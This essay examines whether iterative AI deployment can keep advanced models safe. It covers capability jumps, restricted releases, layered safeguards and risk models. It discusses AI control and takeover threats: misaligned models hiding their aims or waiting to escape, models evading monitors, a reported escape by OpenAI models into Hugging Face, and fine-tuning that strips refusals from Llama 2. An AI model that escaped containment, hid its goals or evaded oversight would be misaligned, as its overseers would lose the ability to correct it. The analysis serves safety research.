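The argument for a first critical try can look immune to evidence, because its defenders may dismiss any good result from a weaker system as something that happened Before. Barak calls this "anti empirical". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the argument holds.

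The complaint is fair about the last step, which nobody can test safely, but people can test how well lessons carry over at each earlier step. A developer could fix a fault in one model, write down how well the fix should work on later ones, and then apply it unchanged to the next several generations. If the fix kept working through large increases in ability, there would be less reason to believe that lessons fail to carry over. There would be more reason to believe this if the fault kept returning in new forms, or if a fix that had worked for years suddenly stopped working.

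Researchers could run a similar test for hidden aims. One team would train some models in a series of increasingly capable ones to conceal a harmful goal, and another would try to identify those models. It would be reassuring if the second team kept succeeding even when the models were better than its members at most tasks. A sharp fall in its success at some level of ability would match critics' predictions. These tests would be more convincing if they also found misaligned models that nobody had made on purpose, since a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

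Some critics have said what would shift their views. When Barak asked, one wanted models to almost entirely stop doing things they can already avoid, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. Another participant warned that developers who aim for zero on such measures can mistake a lower score for progress. The first critic's alternative was for people to completely understand how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, works. Developers could not achieve that just by training away visible faults. But GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the same methods might not work on a model thousands of times larger.

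The *AI 2027* author told Barak that he would expect several opportunities to learn if AIs repeatedly schemed against their developers, took over a data centre or won the trust of the company's leaders, and misbehaved further before anyone shut them down. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models in July 2026 partly fits this description, since the models escaped and people found out. It makes a complete absence of warnings less likely. It would be stronger evidence for Barak's view if developers could show that what they learned from it prevented a different kind of escape by a more capable model.

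A lack of incidents is weak evidence that models are well aligned, because misaligned models waiting for a better chance of success would also cause none. To distinguish the two, developers would need methods for identifying a model's aims that they had already shown to work on models trying to hide their aims.

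## How much changes from one release to the next

Lessons from one AI system help make the next one safe only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison should still work on a chatbot that writes better, but it does much less to prevent harm from an agent that can order the ingredients itself. For iterative deployment, a step between releases is small if the tests and safeguards built for the old model still work for the new one, which developers cannot determine from a version number or a test score.

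### Smooth progress with sudden consequences

The word "continuous" can describe the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, or the scores that models get on tests, or the consequences of using the models. Inputs and scores can rise smoothly while the consequences change suddenly.

Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each tenfold increase in a model's training compute halves its chance of failing at a step. Each attempt costs the attacker $100.

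| Training computation | Success at each step | Success at all 50 steps | Average cost per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 90% | 0.5% | $19,400 |
| 10× | 95% | 8% | $1,300 |
| 100× | 97.5% | 28% | $350 |
| 1,000× | 98.75% | 53% | $190 |

The success rate on single steps rises gradually from 90% to almost 99%. But a criminal who makes $5,000 from a successful attack would lose money with the first model and make a good profit with the second, so the number of attacks could go from almost none to as many as criminals can find victims for. Defenders can also use better models, which may delay or prevent this increase. A misaligned AI that waits to attempt escape until its chance of success is good enough would produce a similar pattern.

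### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind sets out the continuity assumption in unusual detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The company assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. It does not assume that they will grow smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems took over much of the research, capabilities might rise sharply within months, but so would research effort, and the assumption would still hold.

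If capabilities grow smoothly, the company's researchers can extend current trends to predict which dangers come next, prepare for those, and correct their mistakes as models improve. They don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI, but they have to know what current models can do. They value iterative deployment because users will probably find abilities that the company has missed.

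A sudden improvement in a model is tolerable if it does not take the model from complete inability to reliable success in one step. It also has to be rare enough that developers can mount an emergency response when it happens, and narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Google DeepMind's researchers give four reasons for expecting this pattern:

- Technologies that many people are working hard to improve rarely make large jumps. The work divides into many smaller problems, and progress on one is soon held up by another.
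- Average scores over many tests have been fairly predictable. The researchers cite Gadre and colleagues, who forecast the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of the computation.
- Jumps from guessing to over 90% correct on a single task are very rare. The researchers found only a few, such as GPT-3's on a set of arithmetic word problems, which came with more than ten times as much training computation.
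- Specific arguments for a future jump seem weak to them, including the idea that reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once.

These are good reasons to expect averages to rise smoothly. They are weaker reasons to expect the same of particular dangers, as the researchers partly concede. Some apparent jumps disappear if testers give partial credit instead of counting only perfect answers. But people usually care whether the whole task succeeds, and the researchers admit that choosing the smoother measure afterwards may just be hindsight. They also warn that someone outside the company could find a better way to prompt or equip a model already in use, suddenly giving everyone abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

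If progress is less predictable than Google DeepMind assumes, developers need wider safety margins. In the extreme case, the researchers write, protecting adequately against every possible increase in capability becomes too expensive. They would have to reconsider their whole approach if a fundamentally different kind of AI emerged. Even if progress is as predictable as they assume, they say that harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity require precautions in advance. For most risks, they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy, which relies on learning from failures.

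#### What the assumption leaves out

Leaving out calendar time makes the assumption easier to defend but less useful for iterative deployment. Some kinds of learning cannot be sped up much by extra research effort, such as finding a harm that takes months of use to appear. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up safety work as well, so even a sudden jump would look ordinary relative to the work spent preparing for it. That will be true only if developers give safety a large enough share of the automated labour.

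The same paper uses a simple growth model to examine how far automated research could accelerate. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r at 1.25, each doubling of efficiency could take 13% less time than the one before, so if the first took a year, ten doublings would take just under six years instead of ten.

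The paper reports estimates of r by Erdil and colleagues. For computer chess, where the data are best, they put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In other areas the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes its estimate of the speed too high, and growth in computing power, which makes it too low. Google DeepMind concludes that runaway growth is plausible and that developers should prepare for it.

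### The phase-change objection

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI assumes far too much continuity. He worries about phase changes, which are steps between models after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He thinks several have plausibly happened already, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports.

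Mowshowitz expects the most important phase changes to come later, and thinks safeguards are quite likely to fail just as failures become more dangerous. The same increase in ability can cause both. An AI able to evade its monitors can probably also do more harm. A company may also gain a great deal from an AI only when it can remove the last human from a process, which leaves nobody to notice a mistake.

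He still supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions. But he thinks it works only if developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop". He also thinks developers can be bolder when they keep control of a model, because they can do more if something goes wrong.

Developers got through all of his past examples without a disaster, so a phase change need not be a catastrophe. Phase changes are also hard to distinguish from unusually impressive releases. There is some independent evidence that reasoning models were a phase change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities accelerated around the time they appeared. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but on that measure models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which developers had not recently been training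 them. A real change of pace can therefore fail to show up on a particular test.

### A hacking test that went from never to always

The sharpest recent jump is in hacking. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest test of whether an AI can break in without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

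EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11 before a technical fault stopped its last run. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The runs therefore do not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real, defended company. These conditions do less to weaken the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which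 AISI used as a control.

An all-or-nothing test can make progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that nearly succeeds scores the same as one that makes no progress. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular used 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, a rise from 15% to 38%. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. The same underlying progress could produce both results, as in the example of the 50-step attack.

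Models' success rate on an earlier AISI network rose more gradually. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Zero Energy is a possible counterexample to Google DeepMind's assumption. The change looks like the leap from inability to reliability that its researchers considered very rare, and it happened on a long, complex task, the kind they associated with the most serious risks. But it was a single test, and outsiders would need to know how much more computation and research went into Astra to judge whether the change was a jump relative to those inputs.

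OpenAI had expected much of this. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level on its scale of hacking ability. It had rated earlier models only "High". A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

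OpenAI also improved its safeguards. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against Mowshowitz's fear, because the safeguard improved in the same release that increased the potential harm. The improvement may still be too small, because although the share of requests that got through fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, each one could now be far more useful to an attacker.

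The test cannot measure the next improvement, because a stronger model could not score higher than 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a similar difficulty with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether progress is speeding up

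METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It may not apply to messier work without clear answers. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge the strongest part of the case.

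In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that each company may have had a single speed-up from the same new training method. He notes that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, there is less reason to expect the pace to keep doubling.

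Even a reliable figure for the rate of progress would not be enough to determine the size of each step, which also depends on how often a company releases models. If a company improves its models twice as fast and also releases them twice as often, each step is as large as before, but people have half as long to learn from it. If the company keeps its old schedule, each step is twice as large and people have the same amount of time to learn from it.

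A model can also cross a warning threshold without its developer being sure that it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

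OpenAI published data in November 2026 that show a sharper acceleration in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

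The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI may have been catching up. In this account, it failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. The acceleration would then be temporary, but catching up quickly would still mean a large step, which is a problem for anyone relying on steps being small.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's models had learned to reason at length in that time. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve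 scientific problems and write code, among other things.

The broad capability indexes show no break at the point where the loss shows one. METR suggests that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer using iterative deployment could therefore forecast the next model's loss exactly and still not know what new kind of failure to prepare for.

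#### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in capability growth, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. If so, the result fits the company's continuity assumption well, because greater inputs produced a better model.

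A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or it may have been real in October but too small to show in the index. One dangerous ability, such as hacking, could jump even if the overall index is steady.

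### The models the public does not see

Changes between models look larger from outside an AI company than from inside. If a company builds a better model every month but releases only every fourth one, its customers see four months of improvement at once. The company's staff can learn from the three unreleased models in between, but hospitals, regulators and independent researchers cannot.

Estimates of Anthropic's pace can depend on whether internal models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, though it grants that there is a case for this view from public models alone. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and favours a substantial jump at Mythos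 followed by a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one.

The gap in test scores between unreleased and public models is sometimes small. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and differed from them by less than two points on METR's index, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. But a company can get more out of the same model by giving it more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference between companies and ordinary users at roughly 10,000 times.

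A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from it, but if the company keeps building stronger models, its next release will be a bigger step than if it had released the withheld one. Publishing what an unreleased model can do, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, gives outsiders some time to prepare, although they cannot practise with the model itself.

### Going straight to superintelligence

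Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case of this gap. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to make a safe superintelligence their first and only product, and argued that this would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

Keeping weaker systems unreleased has advantages over iterative deployment. It exposes no customers to half-understood models and leaves the company with no product launches to rush. The staff can still build these systems and learn from them in the laboratory. But no outside users would find the faults the staff missed, and society would have no experience of the company's earlier systems. If other developers released nothing either, the first public system would be the largest possible step.

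In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance. His main reason was that people find it very hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet, so they need to see powerful AI rather than just read about it. Once AI began to feel powerful, he expected AI companies to become much more careful about safety, and governments and the public to want to act. He added that superintelligence might take a long time to build, which was a practical reason to change his company's plan of going straight to it. That plan was still the default, he said, but even then the company would release the result gradually.

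Patel had made a more familiar argument for deployment, that engineers made aeroplanes and Linux safer largely by finding and correcting failures in use. Sutskever put more weight on helping people understand what is coming, so his change of view supports gradual release mainly as a way to prepare society. It gives less reason to think that a fix developed on a weak system will still work on a superintelligent one. Releasing a finished superintelligence in stages would be a poor way to test whether the fix works, because the system might be able to take over before the first stage began.

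## How failures are kept small and when early release pays

The harm from a faulty release depends on how often the model fails, how many people use it, how quickly the developer withdraws it and how much damage each failure does. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions and the developer takes five days to withdraw the model. The fault will occur about ten times if the release is limited to 20 companies that each run 10,000 sessions a day, and about 5,000 times if the model is public and runs 100 million sessions a day.

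Limiting release to a small group of users reduces the number of failures but not the size of each one. This protects well against bad advice or faulty code, but much less well against a decisive failure, which would only have to happen once and might not involve outside users.

### Limits on what a model can do

A developer has to restrict what the model can do to make the worst failure smaller. For example, the developer can let an agent read a company's files but not change them, or prepare a payment that a person must approve. These restrictions work whatever the model's aims, as long as it cannot get around them, but they also make the model less useful. An agent that asks permission for every step saves little time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them. Customers therefore tend to grant wider permissions as a model becomes more reliable, so its mistakes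 may become rarer but more damaging.

A developer can also withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Withdrawal prevents further failures, but it cannot recover stolen data or retract a published recipe. It also becomes harder once people rely on the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. That removal was not about safety, and the users who objected missed a familiar chatbot. A hospital that had organised its work around a model would have a much better reason to object.

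### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, to stop refusing harmful requests. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the largest version's refusal rate to about 1% on two tests.

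An open-weight developer can learn from one release and improve the next, but it cannot make users accept a safer version of the model they already have. Most of the caution therefore has to come before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The retrained model stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High", and the company released the models. Retraining a model this way tests its dangers much better than trying it with its safeguards in place. But the test covers only the methods known at the time, and the model will still be available when people have found better ones.

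Some safeguards may still work after someone downloads a model and can alter it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still lacked most of this knowledge after they retrained it on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied with a question.

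Open release has safety benefits too. Independent researchers can examine the parameters without a company's permission, and they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another may add little danger. None of this helps if the first downloadable model at that level of capability turns out to be too dangerous, because the developer will be unable to act on what it learns.

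### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. The main purpose was to let them find and repair flaws in important software before models of similar ability became widely available, rather than to find out whether the model was ready for the public.

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can use it. If other developers need six months to catch up, a browser maker that fixes flaws in two weeks gains a lot, while a hospital whose equipment gets new software every three years gains almost nothing. An open-weight release by another developer would end the head start for all defenders.

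OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a different kind of restricted release. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI made the model available to about 20 partners, each of whom the US government had approved individually (Constantin, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026). The government had asked for the limit while it worked on a framework for evaluating advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. OpenAI agreed but opposed making such previews a permanent requirement.

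By 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, describes the arrangement as the first of its kind for an American frontier model. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

Unusually, someone other than the developer could delay the next stage. But the preview lasted only 12 days, long enough to run a set of tests but too short to see how people come to depend on a model. Vetted companies are safe early users because they have little reason to misuse a model, but this also means a developer learns little from them about how criminals will use it. Vetting customers also could not prevent failures inside the company, where two OpenAI models escaped a test environment that same month.

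### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection. The company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from systems it should not reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. When staff start using the model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's own code, so the company has to rely more on the model's alignment. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious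 users and reserves some of its strongest hacking and biology capabilities for vetted experts. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage.

OpenAI tightened these rules after the July escape. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

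The order of the stages is sensible, but it means OpenAI uses isolation, which protects people even from a model with bad aims, most when the fewest people have access. Once the public has access, the company depends more on alignment, which is the hardest of the four to verify. The stages give it time to check the model's alignment first, so their value depends on how good that check is.

A company's safeguards also have to run everywhere the company thinks they do. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on about 133 million conversations between contractors and the models over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Such a gap is easy to miss because an untested safeguard looks much the same as one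 that works.

### Limited ability as the main protection

An AI that cannot plan or carry out a catastrophe will not cause one on its own, no matter how bad its aims or how poor its safeguards. METR thinks this inability has been the main reason for the low risk from Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished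 examples also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found safeguards stronger or weaker than the report described.

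Safeguards play a limited role in Anthropic's own argument about the worst case. The company first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. If a model were misaligned in that way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It bases its view that such misalignment is unlikely partly on experience with earlier models, but acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make that experience a poor guide.

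A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, and the models' limited ability was also among its reasons then. Models improved greatly over the following year, but METR still relied mostly on what they could not do.

If failures have stayed small because the AI systems were weak, a good safety record is little evidence that the safeguards will contain more capable systems. Each more capable release also loses some of the protection that weakness gave the previous one.

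It is becoming hard to tell how much of that protection is left. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and pursued the wrong measures of success. The protection has already weakened in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet its "Critical" threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

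### Whether safeguards fail together

Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a very good one if they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail in exactly the same cases.

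Dung and Mai asked which of these patterns better describes alignment. They considered whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability, early deception by the model, or AI systems that cooperate against their human overseers.

The techniques that are cheapest to use share the most weaknesses. Three of them train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor. All three share five weaknesses: capability jumps, early deception, bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and lessons that the model generalises in a dangerous way. The last threatens six of the seven techniques. A developer that combined all three kinds of feedback would have much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses.

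Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive one. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it does not depend on people being able to judge answers. Together they avoid nearly all of the seven weaknesses, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model. The technique with the fewest clear weaknesses is a proposed "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt it.

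These are judgements from the literature, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion are a problem for iterated amplification. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and access restrictions, which are among OpenAI's four layers and differ from training methods much more than training methods differ from each other.

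Even very different layers can share a weakness, though. A model that is much better at hacking is harder to isolate, and if it is also better at recognising tests and hiding its reasoning, it is harder to align and monitor as well. Suppose that isolation, monitoring and alignment fail independently, each 10% of the time with the current model. All three then fail together in 0.1% of cases. If a more capable model triples each failure rate, all three fail together in 2.7% of cases, 27 times as often. This can happen without a shared hidden flaw, because all three safeguards relied partly on the model's limited ability.

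### Older rules for trying out hazardous technologies

Long before AI companies adopted iterative deployment, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning about dangerous technologies by trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed what he called "trial without error", the demand that people prove a technology safe before they try it. He argued that nobody can know the effects of something untried, so this rule would block the experience that makes things safer. It would also preserve existing dangers that the new technology might remove. One of his examples was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.

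Wildavsky preferred resilience, a general ability to cope with trouble, to anticipation, the prevention of particular dangers in advance. Most predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent on them cannot be spent on the ones that do. But he accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Writing about nuclear power in 1980, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them promptly. Iterative deployment depends on nearly the same conditions. Wildavsky's argument is strong when they hold, but it does little to show that a particular technology meets them.

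In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere, and asked why the feared disasters had mostly not happened. They found that the more successful cases shared an approach. Regulators first protected people against the worst plausible outcome, then worked to reduce the uncertainty by testing as well as waiting for experience, and relaxed or tightened the precautions as they learned.

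Genetic engineering was the clearest example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned the experiments it considered most dangerous and required special laboratories and weakened bacteria for others. Researchers then tested some of the feared outcomes directly, and the agency began to relax the rules within a few years. The precautions were stricter than necessary, but they delayed research only modestly.

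Nuclear power is a less comfortable parallel. American regulators at first relied on a strong building around each reactor to contain an accident. By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melting core might break through the building, and regulators had to work harder to prevent meltdowns. OpenAI has had a similar experience with isolated computing environments, which were adequate for weaker models.

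AI companies now accept much of the rule to protect first and then learn. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument backed by evidence, as in aviation. But OpenAI describes that standard as a goal to work towards, and it reached this position only after its models had escaped, whereas Morone and Woodhouse would have wanted the precautions first.

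In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for running that experiment responsibly. Leading AI companies meet several of these conditions reasonably well for the models they host. They monitor use, can stop the experiment, and often increase its scale deliberately.

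They do much less well on some of van de Poel's other conditions. One is that there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, but OpenAI's simulations of deployment show that there often is. Van de Poel also wants the people affected to know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to leave. A ChatGPT customer can close their account, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in an OpenAI security test. He also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. The government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview came closest to this, but OpenAI did not want that role to become permanent.

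Hardly any widely used technology would have met all 16 conditions when it was new, and van de Poel does not claim that every condition must always be met in full. The conditions are most useful for showing where the developers' account is incomplete, since a company can learn efficiently from its failures while other people are harmed by them.

### When waiting is worth the delay

Economists have studied the same choice by weighing the benefits of early use against the value of knowing more first. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about where that knowledge comes from and whether people can reverse the decision.

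Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development is irreversible, so preserving the land keeps both options open. If people expect to learn more, the chance to act on that knowledge has value, and developing now destroys it. A positive expected benefit is therefore not enough to justify developing now, even if people are not especially afraid of risk.

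An invented example shows how this applies to AI. Suppose that releasing a model now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year, it has a 90% chance of bringing a further 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Releasing it now is worth 10 + 90 − 50, or 50 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of research would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 90 on average, because the developer would release it only if it was safe.

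That result changes if the developer can withdraw the model after a year and avoid the loss, or if only actual use reveals the danger. In the second case, a developer that waits a year learns nothing about the danger, and releasing the model then is worth 90 − 50, or 40.

| How people learn about the danger | Can the developer withdraw the model in time? | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting a year |
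|---|---|---|---|
| From a year of research | No | 50 | 90 |
| From a year of research | Yes | 100 | 90 |
| Only from use | No | 50 | 40 |
| Only from use | Yes | 100 | 40 |

Waiting is better only in the first row, where research produces the knowledge and the harm is irreversible.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman developed a fuller model for AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one, and each sector can adopt it at a different time. The technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case a disaster arrives at an unknown date and some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, and the number of sectors using it does not affect how fast they learn.

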